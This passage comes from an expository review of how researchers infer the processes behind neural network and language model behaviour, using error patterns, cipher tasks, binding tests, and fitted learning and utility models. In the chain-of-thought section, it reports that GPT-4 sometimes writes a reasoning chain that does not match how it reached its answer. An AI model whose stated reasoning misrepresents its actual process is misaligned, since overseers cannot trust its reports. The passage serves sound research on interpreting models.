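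Simplicity is a less reliable guide. The Bayesian information criterion gives the running value and the weighted sum the same score, since they have the same parameters and the same likelihood. If "simple" means easy for the system, then which model is simpler depends on the system. Updating one number is easy for a person, whereas a transformer's attention layers take weighted sums over the prompt as their basic operation. Anderson faced a similar conflict. A theory with one abstract code for both pictures and words is simpler, but well-designed computer systems tend to use separate formats for separate kinds of information, which suggested three codes.

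In 1978, Anderson thought that only decisive physiological data could establish what a representation is like, and he saw little prospect of getting any. The prospect of getting comparable data is better for neural networks with open weights, though a partial recording of a network's internal activity can still fit competing explanations equally well.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) ranks three claims that people make when they use language models to account for human decisions. Prediction requires only that the model fit people's choices well, preferably choices it has not seen. Generating a rationale requires an account that readers find plausible and coherent. Explanation requires evidence that the account tracks whatever produced the decision,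 which a good fit and a plausible story do not provide, even together.

The same ranking applies to process models of networks. "A rule with two learning rates predicts this network's choices" is a prediction. "The network is an optimist" is a rationale, which is tempting because it turns two fitted numbers into a character trait. "The network compares each payout with a stored value and gives more weight to payouts that exceed that value" is an explanation. To support an explanation, Wang would have a researcher name the exact target, show that weaker accounts fail where this one succeeds, use a test suited to the target, and limit the claim to the tasks and populations tested. For example, a researcher would test a claim about which information a system uses by hiding some of that information, and a claim about sensitivity to losses by presenting the same outcomes as gains.

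A prediction is enough for many purposes. A company that wants to know whether its shopping assistant will keep returning to a supplier after one good delivery can use either the running value or the weighted sum, since both give the same forecasts. The difference matters to someone who plans to find the stored value inside the network and change it, because a network that recomputes the weighted sum each time may not store one.

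## Experiments that infer the process from patterns of error

Processes that give the same correct answers often make different mistakes, as the two methods of multiplication did. A diagnostic experiment tests a network on inputs where the candidate processes would make different mistakes. The analysis may only require counting the answers, without fitting any parameters.

A pattern of errors can rule out a process, but it can't confirm one on its own, because other processes may produce the same pattern, or the network may have learned it from its training data for an unrelated reason. Control conditions are meant to exclude these alternatives, and the studies below vary widely in how well their controls do so. Most of the networks they tested date from 2017 to 2024, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use some of the experimental designs.

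### Shape or colour

Ritter and colleagues tested whether Inception, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, shares children's preference for shape over colour. Each trial used pictures of three objects: a probe, one that matched it only in shape, and one that matched it only in colour. Inception's last layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the researchers gave the probe the label of whichever other picture had the more similar list. They and the network matched the probe by shape 68% of the time on 50 sets of pictures from a child-development laboratory, and 97% of the time on 30 sets that one of the researchers collected from Google Images.

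Ritter and colleagues then compared 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies reached nearly identical accuracy, but their shape preference on the laboratory pictures varied, with an average of 62.8% and a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. They concluded that otherwise identical networks converge to qualitatively different solutions. That conclusion may be too strong, because five points is only two or three picture sets out of 50. If every copy had the same 63% chance of choosing shape on each set, the standard deviation would have been larger, at 6.8 points. Variation between copies is also a problem for later work on language models, because companies usually release only one trained copy of each model, so outsiders cannot check whether a result would hold for copies with different starting weights.

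The results show that the network does not group these objects mainly by colour, but they do not establish that it uses shape. In one set, the probe is a silver tuning fork, the shape match is a black tuning fork and the colour match is a silver guitar capo. The network could choose the black fork because of any feature that tuning forks share, including details much smaller than the outline. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated outline from surface texture, using images such as a cat covered in elephant skin, and found that networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified the images by texture. Ritter and colleagues had tested shape only against colour, so the two results are compatible.

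### A rule or the nearest example

Suppose a learner sees a red square labelled "dax", a red circle labelled "dax" and a blue circle labelled "wug", and must then label a blue square. A learner that has found the simplest rule, that red things are dax and blue things are wug, will answer "wug". A learner that compares the blue square with its stored examples will find it equally similar to the blue circle and the red square, and will be equally likely to give either label.

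In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran this test on small transformers they had trained, using lists of numbers instead of colours and shapes. The networks always followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training, and so stored the information in their weights, but gave the two labels equally often when the examples appeared only in the input.

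An even split could also mean that the network was guessing, so Chan and colleagues included examples with a third label, which a guessing network would have used too. They also showed the equivalent of the blue circle twice as often as the other examples, so that neither label was more common. A network that follows a colour rule on half the trials and a shape rule on the other half would still split its answers evenly, but its probabilities on individual trials would be close to zero or one, while those of a network that weighs both similarities each time would stay near one half.

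A language model may also favour colour or shape for reasons unrelated to the examples. Chan and colleagues gave the task in words to a model with 70 billion parameters, and included a control condition in which neither feature predicted the label better than the other. In that condition the model favoured colour. Compared with this baseline, it relied more often on colour when colour predicted the label, and more often on shape when shape did, which suggests that it was partly following rules. The increase was smaller in a model with 7 billion parameters and close to zero in one with 1 billion.

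Size alone does not seem to explain this, because enlarging the small transformers had no such effect. But after training on sequences they could solve only by using a rule, they followed rules from the input as well. The same architecture can therefore produce either pattern, depending on its training data, so neither pattern shows how transformers in general learn from examples.

### Errors predicted from the training objective

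McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, did not borrow a test from psychology. They used a form of rational analysis, working out which errors to expect from a network trained to predict internet text. A model that predicts text well should give the output that is most probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\; P(\text{output})$$

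The first factor on the right reflects how well an output matches the input, and the second reflects how common that output is in general. Decoding a cipher has only one correct answer, so the first factor should be zero for every other output and the second should make no difference. But a trained network only approximates these probabilities, so wrong answers keep some probability and common text has an advantage.

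Suppose a message decodes to "Well, if they don't code, so be it". The network's reading of the letters favours "code" over "come" by 50 to 1, but "come" is 1,000 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying these odds gives 20 to 1 in favour of "come", the wrong word. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on such sentences, which they made by changing one word in ordinary ones. The models restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the correct one, for example turning "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own". This supports the theory better than a low score would, because the theory predicted the particular wrong answer.

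GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a scrambled one. It reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was not. The difference was largest when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. Ku and colleagues report that it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is much more common in text.

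If longer lists were harder to count, 30 would be the harder case. McCoy and colleagues controlled for length by choosing numbers at least twice as common as each of their four nearest neighbours, two below and two above. The neighbours average to the number itself, so the average list length is the same, and accuracy was still much higher for the common number.

The cipher results also have a good control. The cipher moves each letter 13 places, half the alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences and encoded only 21%. The difference must come from the text, and only decoding produces ordinary English. GPT-4 also spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, which counts against another possible explanation, that it doesn't know how the word fragments it reads are spelled.

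GPT-4 also did better on tasks that appear more often in training text. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy but into reverse alphabetical order with only 32%, and alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often in web text. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which appear about equally often in web text. This suggests that the gap for words is not simply due to reverse order being harder in itself. The published version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), found the same effects of probability in five language models from four companies.

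These errors show that the network does not simply run the decoding or counting algorithm, but they don't show what it does instead. McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at Marr's computational level and do not claim that a language model computes the two factors in Bayes' rule. Any process that approximates the probabilities of text might make the same mistakes.

### Four processes and their error curves

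Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, took the next step and asked which process a model uses when it decodes a cipher one letter at a time in a written chain of thought. They varied how far the cipher moves each letter. A shift of 3, for example, turns CAT into FDW. Shifts are useful because the most common one online, 13, is also the one that requires the most steps, so a network that has memorised it and a network that counts through the alphabet should behave differently there. They compared four candidates:

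| Candidate process | Accuracy as the shift grows from 1 to 25 | Effect of the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | Perfect throughout | None |
| Step-by-step rule with random slips | Falls, then recovers if the network can count in either direction | None |
| Memory of ciphers seen in training | Much higher at 13 than at rarer shifts | None |
| Choice of the most probable answer | No particular shape | Higher for common words |

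The second curve arises because errors accumulate over steps. If each step through the alphabet succeeds 99% of the time, a seven-letter word with a shift of 1 takes seven steps and is correct 93% of the time. With a shift of 12, it takes 84 steps and is correct 43% of the time. A shift of 25 backward is the same as a shift of 1 forward, so a network that takes the shorter route becomes more accurate again as shifts approach 25.

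GPT-4's results combined the last three patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift grew to 12, jumped at 13 and rose again as the shift approached 25. Accuracy was also much higher for real words than for nonsense such as "xcbrouw". In a regression, the number of steps, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer each had a separate effect. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. When Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same problem with numbers in place of letters, it was nearly perfect, so its errors with letters did not come from the arithmetic.

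The individual mistakes are even more informative than the curves. Decoding a shift of 22 requires moving each letter back 22 places or forward 4. GPT-4 sometimes moved back 4, which is the right number of steps in the wrong direction. A network that had only memorised ciphers or guessed likely words would not be expected to make this mistake so often.

GPT-4 did not always follow its own chain of thought, so the chain is not always an accurate record of the process. For example, the model might write S, T, A, Z and then answer "STAY". With a shift of 4, it wrote a wrong chain and then gave the right answer in 34 of 100 trials with probable words, but in only 1 of 100 with improbable ones. The written letters still mattered, because when Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, accuracy dropped to about what it had been without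 any reasoning.

### Do reasoning models still make these errors?

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to "Embers" by the same team, repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model did much better than its predecessors on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

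For o1, the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. The tasks had possibly become too easy to reveal one, so McCoy and colleagues made some of them harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was again clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. The length of its hidden reasoning also revealed differences that accuracy did not. Its accuracy at forming acronyms was 100% from first letters and 99.9% from second letters, but it used far more tokens for second letters, which is the rarer task. Near-perfect accuracy on a test is therefore poor evidence that a network has lost an earlier bias.

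McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources for the remaining bias, and the error rates are consistent with either. The model may drift towards probable text as it writes its reasoning, or it may compare several lines of reasoning and favour those that end in a probable answer.

Later work has found similar errors. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o reasoned correctly through a cipher whose answer was two nonsense words, "rakibo zlmqwe", and then wrote "ranker zlmqwe". *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a prompting method that improves decoding most at the less common shifts, and suggests that it helps models handle letters that wrap around the end of the alphabet. The models it tested include o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which are now old, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is still unknown.

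*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (November 2026) measures the bias more directly with a control. It gives small models from Google and Meta random strings of letters as if they were coded messages, with the 26 possible shifts as the candidate answers. A random string decodes to nonsense at every shift, so it contains no evidence for any particular one. If a model consistently favours a shift of 13, that bias must come from its prior.

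### Search, counting and swapped features in images

A person looking for a green circle among red circles finds it at once, no matter how many red ones there are. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts takes longer as the number of letters grows, and people who have to answer quickly make more mistakes. Psychologists explain this by the difficulty of binding, or keeping track of which colour goes with which shape. People manage it by attending to one object at a time. When they can't, they sometimes report a combination that isn't there, such as a red square in a picture of a green square and a red circle.

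Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave similar tests to four models that accept images as well as text: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four perfectly detected an object of a different colour among as many as 50 others. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. They counted up to about five objects well but did much worse with six or more, which is close to the limit of four to six objects that people can judge without counting. They also made more errors describing a scene when its objects shared features in ways that made them easy to mix up. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could report a yellow X.

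Campbell and colleagues argue that the models process all the objects at once and represent them with a shared set of features. A model with a separate code for every combination, such as "green triangle", could not mix up its objects' colours, but what it learned about green triangles would not help it with green squares. Shared features allow that learning to transfer, but they also make it possible for the objects to interfere with one another. On this view, the swaps are evidence about how the models represent objects as well as about parallel processing.

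The drop in search performance could come from poor shape perception rather than a failure to bind features. Colour alone identifies the green circle, but finding the green L also requires telling Ls from Ts in a crowded image, so a model that binds features perfectly but distinguishes small shapes poorly would show the same drop. A search for an L among Ts of the same colour would separate the two explanations, but all the single-feature searches in the study used colour.

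Small numbers are more common than large ones in training text, so the account in "Embers" also predicts good counting up to five and worse counting after that. But Campbell and colleagues found that, with the number of objects held constant, the models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. The frequency of the number cannot explain this difference, because the correct answer is the same in both cases. Interference can explain it if the models' representations of objects overlap less when the objects differ more. However, the prompts told the models to describe each object before giving a total, and it is easy to lose one's place in a list of identical red circles, so the errors might also come from writing the list.

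The scene descriptions leave a similar doubt. Campbell and colleagues scored them by the number of changes needed to correct them, which counts missing objects and swapped colours together. Separately counting combinations that were not in the picture would test the explanation more directly.

Their best control puts each pair of objects in a separate image. In one task, the models had to decide which of two pairs had the same relations as a third pair, such as "same shape, different colour". GPT-4v identified all the objects' features in 85% of the problems when the three pairs shared one image, and in 100% when each pair had its own image. It could therefore recognise the shapes and colours, and its errors came from having to process them together. Those errors may still have come from crowding in general, rather than from swapping features between objects. Gemini solved 56% of the matching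 problems with one image and only 60% with three, even though it identified all the features in both conditions, so its difficulty was probably with the relations.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes vision-language models as markedly worse at binding than the brain, especially when objects are crowded or share features, though the studies it cites for this date from 2023 to 2025. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) looked for the cause inside the models. They found that the models bind features using spatial indices, which act as labels for places in the image regardless of what is there, and they traced binding errors directly to failures of this mechanism. The behavioural tests had pointed to a problem with binding but had not suggested that the models use spatial indices.

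## Learning models fitted to language models' choices

Counting a language model's errors works well when a single answer can reveal the process behind it. Learning from rewards is harder to study this way because it happens over dozens of choices, each of which depends on earlier payouts. Researchers therefore fit learning models to these choices and interpret the parameters.

Most of these studies have language models choose between slot machines or do a similar task. The best-known finding is that the language models learn much more from outcomes that are better than expected than from those that are worse. Another possible explanation is that they tend to repeat their earlier choices, and the learning models fitted in that work could not be used to distinguish the two.

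### Claude at the slot machines

Schubert and colleagues ran their 96-choice casino task 50 times with Claude v1.3. Both machines paid out 25% of the time in one casino and 75% in another. In the remaining two casinos, one machine paid out 25% of the time and the other 75%. Claude's average regret, the money it missed by not making the best choice, fell from 9 cents on the first visit to a casino to 5 cents on the last. Choosing at random would lose about 6 cents in expected payouts, so Claude still had a lot of room to improve.

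The two-rate model beat the one-rate model with an average posterior probability of 0.93. The learning rate was 0.87 for outcomes that were better than expected and 0.10 for those that were worse. At these rates, a single win raises a machine's value from 0.25 to about 0.47, and it takes six losses in a row to bring the value back below 0.25. Schubert and colleagues call this asymmetry an optimism bias. People show it in the same task, though less strongly.

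In a further experiment, Claude was also told what the other machine would have paid. Payouts were now a gain or loss of one point, and Schubert and colleagues fitted four learning rates, for good and bad surprises on the chosen and the unchosen machine. The rates were again higher for good surprises on the chosen machine, but higher for bad surprises on the unchosen one. Both patterns favour the choice Claude had already made, so a simpler model can use just two rates, one for payouts that confirm the choice and one for payouts that count against it. This model came out best with a probability of 0.92 over 24 runs. "Optimism" is therefore not quite the right word, since an optimist would also give more weight to good surprises on the unchosen machine.

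In some blocks of the last experiment, another player made half the visits, which the prompt reported in lines such as "someone else played Machine H and received 1.0 point". When Claude made the choice, its learning rate was 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. For the other player's payouts, a model with a single learning rate fit better than one with separate rates, with a probability of 0.77. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry disappears when someone else chooses.

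A probability of 0.77 is weaker evidence for the single-rate version than it might seem. That version has one parameter fewer, and with 240 free choices per run, the BIC would give it a probability of 0.94 if the extra rate did not improve the fit at all. The actual probability was lower, so the extra rate must have helped in some runs. The rate for good surprises also fell from 0.87 in the first experiment to 0.35 in this one, so it describes Claude in a particular task, not a fixed trait.

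### Agents trained only on slot machines

To find out why the asymmetry might arise, Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers only on slot machine games, using meta-reinforcement learning. This method trains a network on many short games so that its weights encode a strategy for learning a new one. Each of the 5,000 training episodes used new, randomly drawn payout probabilities. At every step, the network received its last choice and the payout as input, and training adjusted the weights to increase its total winnings. The researchers then froze the weights and ran the three experiments, so any further learning had to happen in context, as it does in Claude.

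This kind of training tends to produce a nearly optimal strategy, so the comparison is a rational analysis by simulation. The agents won more than Claude or people did, and they showed all three patterns. In the basic task, the two-rate model fitted their choices with a probability of 0.99.

These agents were not trained on human text, so a network can show the asymmetry without having picked it up from human writing. The asymmetry may simply earn more in these tasks. That doesn't establish why Claude shows it, because Claude's training mostly rewarded predicting text. A better test would be a task in which the asymmetry loses money. If Claude still showed it there, the explanation that it comes from optimal play would look much weaker. Schubert and colleagues leave that test to future work.

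The agents' learning rates also come from the same fitted models as Claude's, so any flaw in those models would affect both sets of rates. An agent trained to maximise winnings has good reason to settle on one machine and stop exploring, which could look like asymmetric learning even if it isn't.

### The same measurement in 35 networks

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) turned seven psychology experiments into a standard test battery and ran it on 35 language models. One of the experiments is nearly the same casino task, with ten runs of 96 choices per language model and payouts of one dollar or nothing. It yields two of the battery's ten behavioural measures: the learning rate of the one-rate model and the optimism bias, defined as $\alpha^{+} - \alpha^{-}$ in the two-rate model.

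Coda-Forno and colleagues describe seven of the better-known networks in detail, including GPT-4, Claude 1 and versions of Llama 2. All seven did well at the task. Their learning rates were mostly high, and every network except Google's text-bison had a very strong optimism bias. The best argument for fitting a model is that a benchmark that counted only winnings would not have shown how text-bison differs from the others.

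*CogBench* always computes the gap between the two rates, without first checking whether two are needed to explain a network's choices. It shows that the asymmetry is not limited to one network, but it shares two authors and most of its prompt with the Claude study, so any problem with the original measurement would appear in all 35 networks.

### Near-optimal scores and unlike-human parameters

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with 360 people on three tasks. Each model played each task 120 times and wrote a short justification before every choice, whereas Claude only had to name a machine in the casino task.

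The Iowa Gambling Task has the most to do with learning. The player draws 80 cards from four decks. Two decks pay well at first but lose in the long run, and the other two pay less but come out ahead. All five networks chose the good decks more often than people did, and four came close to standard algorithms for this type of problem. Li and colleagues fitted one learning model to everyone. It updates the value of deck $j$ by

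$$E_j(t) = A\,E_j(t-1) + \delta_j(t)\,u(t)$$

where $\delta_j(t)$ is 1 for the deck just chosen and 0 for the others, and $u(t)$ is the subjective value of the payout. Outcome sensitivity is an exponent on the payout, and loss aversion multiplies losses. The averages were:

| | $A$ | Choice consistency | Outcome sensitivity | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
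| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.87 |

Li and colleagues call $A$ the learning rate, but it works almost in reverse of the Rescorla-Wagner rate because it multiplies the old value, so a high $A$ means slow forgetting. After ten rounds, a payout keeps about 80% of its weight for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for the average person. By the paper's own equation, then, the networks weight recent and past outcomes more evenly than people do, although the paper describes the opposite. This is unsurprising, since the prompt lists every past round and people have to remember them.

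The difference in outcome sensitivity is large and easier to interpret. Doubling a payout raises its subjective value by about 93% for GPT-4o but only 25% for people. This difference, which is not apparent from the scores alone, could help explain why the networks found the good decks sooner.

The other two tasks show how a fitted parameter can be misleading. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player sees how many of ten boxes are red or blue, guesses which colour hides a coin, and places a bet. All five networks nearly always chose the more common colour, which is the best choice. The fitted model represents this with a "probability distortion" exponent, which exaggerates the odds and is capped at 5. GPT-4o and o4-mini averaged 4.98 and 4.99. Li and colleagues infer that the networks perceive likely events as even likelier than they are. But a network that always picked the more common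 colour would also push the exponent to its limit, without misperceiving the odds.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player must work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. One parameter, which sets how far the player's attention moves towards a rule after a correct answer, was 0.9997 for GPT-4o and 0.9974 for people. This difference could hardly affect any choice, but it comes to almost 19 standard deviations because the estimates within each group are nearly identical. The fitting method pulls individual estimates towards a group average, which may be why they vary so little. Error counts are more informative here. People made fewer errors from sticking to an old rule than errors of other kinds, while every network except DeepSeek-R1 made more.

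### Stubborn choices between two planets

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to search for gold on two planets, X and Y. They ran 200 games of 100 choices for each network under each of four sampling settings. In one version of the game, both planets yielded gold 25% of the time. In the other, X yielded gold 75% of the time and Y 25%.

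When the planets were equally good, no strategy could earn more than another, and all three networks found gold about 25 times in 100. Their choices were still very uneven. The first choice was almost always X. At the lowest sampling temperature, DeepSeek chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of games, Gemini in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9% of the time. Raising the temperature usually made the networks slightly less likely to stay with one planet.

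Wang and colleagues fitted a Rescorla-Wagner model with one learning rate. The rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 for equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 for unequal ones. In all but one case, the inverse temperature $\beta$ was almost exactly 5, the highest value the fit allowed. They conclude that the networks learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

A parameter stuck at its limit usually indicates a problem with the model. A planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time should be valued at about 0.25, and an unvisited planet keeps its starting value of 0. With $\beta$ at 5, the softmax rule then gives a probability of 0.78 for staying, so the fitted model predicts a switch on more than a fifth of trials. The networks switched far less often. Wang and colleagues first write that the limit did not distort the result, but later suggest that adding a tendency to repeat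 choices might show that the model was misspecified. The later view seems right, and the switching rates describe the networks better than the fit does.

The models also start from different values, which may help explain why low learning rates seem to contradict Claude's 0.87. Schubert and colleagues start each machine at the average payout, and Wang and colleagues start each planet at zero. In the earlier worked example, the one-rate model gave only a 0.35 chance of choosing machine A again after a win and a loss. If both machines start at zero instead of 0.25, A ends at 0.125 and the untried machine stays at 0, so the chance rises to 0.78. Whether a network that stays with A after a loss looks asymmetric therefore depends on the starting value.

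### How repetition can look like asymmetric learning

Suppose a network treats good and bad surprises alike but also tends to repeat its recent choices. Researchers model this tendency with a choice trace $C$ for each option. After every choice, the trace of the chosen option moves part of the way towards 1 and the other trace moves the same fraction of the way towards 0, whatever the payout. The traces then enter the choice rule alongside the values:

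$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[V(A)-V(B)] \;-\; \varphi\,[C(A)-C(B)]}}$$

The parameter $\varphi$ sets the strength of the repetition. Suppose the network chooses A four times in a row, and the first three payouts are a win and then two losses. The table compares three models of this sequence, all with $\beta = 10$ and starting values of 0.25. The repeating model has $\varphi = 3$ and traces that move halfway each time.

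| Probability of choosing A | One rate (0.5) | Two rates (0.9 and 0.1) | One rate (0.5) plus repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a win | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| After a win and a loss | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| After a win and two losses | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| All three choices together | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The model with one rate and no repetition fits poorly because it predicts that the network will leave A after the losses. Either of the other models can explain why the network stays. If a researcher compares only the one-rate and two-rate models, the two-rate model fits much better, even if the network actually learns equally from good and bad surprises and tends to repeat its choices. The low fitted rate for bad surprises then results from leaving repetition out of the model.

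The additional experiments with Claude don't settle the matter. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated learners that learn equally from good and bad outcomes, tend to repeat their choices, and see what the other option would have paid. Fitting a model without a repetition term to these learners' choices produced a false confirmation bias, with the same reversal for the unchosen option that Claude showed. A tendency to repeat one's own choices also wouldn't apply to another player's visits, so it could explain why the asymmetry disappeared for those visits. That result does count against a simpler habit of naming whichever machine appears most often in the prompt, because the other player's visits appear there too.

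None of the four studies above included a separate repetition term. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process might explain their pattern, but say that experiments with people had not yet provided evidence for the alternatives. However, Sugawara and Katahira had published such evidence three years earlier.

Forgetting, like repetition, is a rival explanation to two learning rates. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated search that started from a two-rate model of human learning and replaced it with a model that combines a single rate with gradual forgetting of unchosen options. This model predicts that the longer people have ignored an option, the more slowly they will return to it once it becomes the better one.

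### The dispute in research on people

Kentaro Katahira pointed out the problem in 2018. Sugawara and Katahira later tested it in a web experiment with 143 people in each of two conditions. When they fitted the usual two-rate model, it showed the familiar bias towards good surprises. The bias disappeared when they added a repetition term covering several past choices, but a term covering only the latest choice did not remove it. They then reanalysed two older datasets. The reported bias towards good surprises mostly vanished in one, but a bias towards bad surprises remained in the other.

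Stefano Palminteri, whose group had reported much of the evidence for the bias, replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023). He reanalyzed nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 trials. Adding gradual repetition significantly reduced the bias, but it remained in most of the experiments and in all of them taken together. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, also cite a meta-analysis that found both the bias and gradual repetition in people.

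Even a model that includes both confirmation bias and a tendency to repeat choices may overestimate the bias. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran fitted a model with repetition but no confirmation bias to participants' choices in ten experiments, then used it to simulate new choices. When they fitted a model with both processes to the simulated choices, they found a false confirmation bias in nearly every experiment. With few trials per person, the data do not fully separate the two processes. The usual priors also pull the repetition parameter towards zero, so the fitted model accounts for the remaining repetition with biased learning rates.

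They solve this by calculating how large a bias the fit would produce if learning were symmetric, and accepting only a bias larger than that. Some of the published biases fail this test, but others pass, as does the overall effect across studies. So people probably do learn asymmetrically, though less than the early fits suggested.

That conclusion does not automatically apply to language models, which may repeat choices for other reasons, such as a tendency to predict repeated phrases in text. A rule that only repeats past choices, like Wilson and Collins's choice kernel, can also fit well without learning anything. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found this again in a task where the better machine keeps changing.

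Language models make the two explanations easier to separate, because a researcher can write any history into the prompt. One useful history has only losses on machine A and no visits to machine B. In the two-rate model with equal starting values, A's value is then below B's, so no pair of learning rates can make A the more likely choice. The repeating model in the table still gives A the higher probability, 0.56 after one loss and 0.59 after two. The researcher would also need to vary the machines' letters, as in the casino task.

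### Fits to newer models

Networks that reason at length before answering may behave differently. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested 46 people and 36 combinations of language model and reasoning setting, with models including GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The player sees four buttons, one of which lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to identify the 90% button. Some buttons are blocked on each round, which helps to distinguish pressing a button out of habit from pressing it because of the evidence.

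The fitted model starts from the correct Bayesian probabilities and allows several departures from them. One parameter sets whether early or late evidence counts for more, another sets how strictly the final answer follows the evidence, and a third measures "inertia", the tendency to press the same button again. Guiomar and colleagues tested their model more thoroughly than the models in the slot-machine studies were tested. Its parameters passed a recovery test, it predicted unseen choices better than each player's overall button frequencies did, and simulated games reproduced most of the differences between players.

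Inertia was highest in several of the weaker networks, and longer reasoning tended to reduce it. Longer reasoning also made networks weight early and late evidence more evenly. After 15 presses, GPT-5's final answer had an average probability, given the evidence, of 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with it. Unlike these scores, the fit separates how networks used evidence from how they gathered it. Reasoning greatly improved their use of the evidence they had, but did much less to improve their choice of which buttons to press to get it.

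Repetition in language models is therefore measurable, and it varies with how much a network reasons. But red and green lights carry no reward in this task, so the task can't be used to test whether GPT-5 learns more from good outcomes than from bad ones. The inertia term also covers only the latest press, and a term of that kind failed to remove the false bias in Sugawara and Katahira's data. Wang and colleagues have published the records of all their games, so anyone could refit the games with separate learning rates and a longer-lasting repetition term.

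## Utility models fitted to what language models say and prefer

In the slot-machine studies, the network's goal was known to be winning money, and the researchers fitted models of how it learned. Requests to a chatbot often involve several goals at once. Someone who shares a bad poem may want a reply that is both honest and kind, but a more honest reply is usually less kind. Researchers can study such conflicts with a utility model. A utility is a number that measures how well an option serves a goal. The researchers define a utility for each goal a speaker might have, assume that the speaker tends to pick the option with the highest weighted sum of utilities, and estimate the weights from the speaker's choices.

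Fitting these utility models resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, rather than for behaviour that earns a given reward. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, draw the connection because developers train chatbots partly on judgements of which replies are better, and it is hard to inspect what a network learns to favour from them. They fix three goals in advance and treat each choice separately, so they only have to estimate a few numbers.

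### From the literal listener to the second-order speaker

The model comes from *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (2020), where Yoon, Tessler and colleagues built it to explain how people comment on a friend's work. It belongs to the rational speech act framework, which describes speakers and listeners as reasoning about each other in layers.

The bottom layer is a literal listener, $L_0$, who hears an utterance $u$ about a cake and considers how many stars $s$ the speaker would give it. If $m(u,s)$ is the probability that the utterance is literally true of a cake with that rating, then

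$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto m(u,s)\,P(s)$$

A first-order speaker, $S_1$, chooses words for this listener. The speaker wants the listener to guess the true rating, and also wants the listener to feel good, which here means believing that the rating is high. The number $\phi$ sets the balance, from pure kindness at 0 to pure informativeness at 1:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s,\phi) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\big(\phi \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + (1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}_{L_0}(s \mid u)\big)\Big)$$

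The last term is the number of stars the listener expects after hearing $u$. The parameter $\alpha$ works like the inverse temperature in the learning models.

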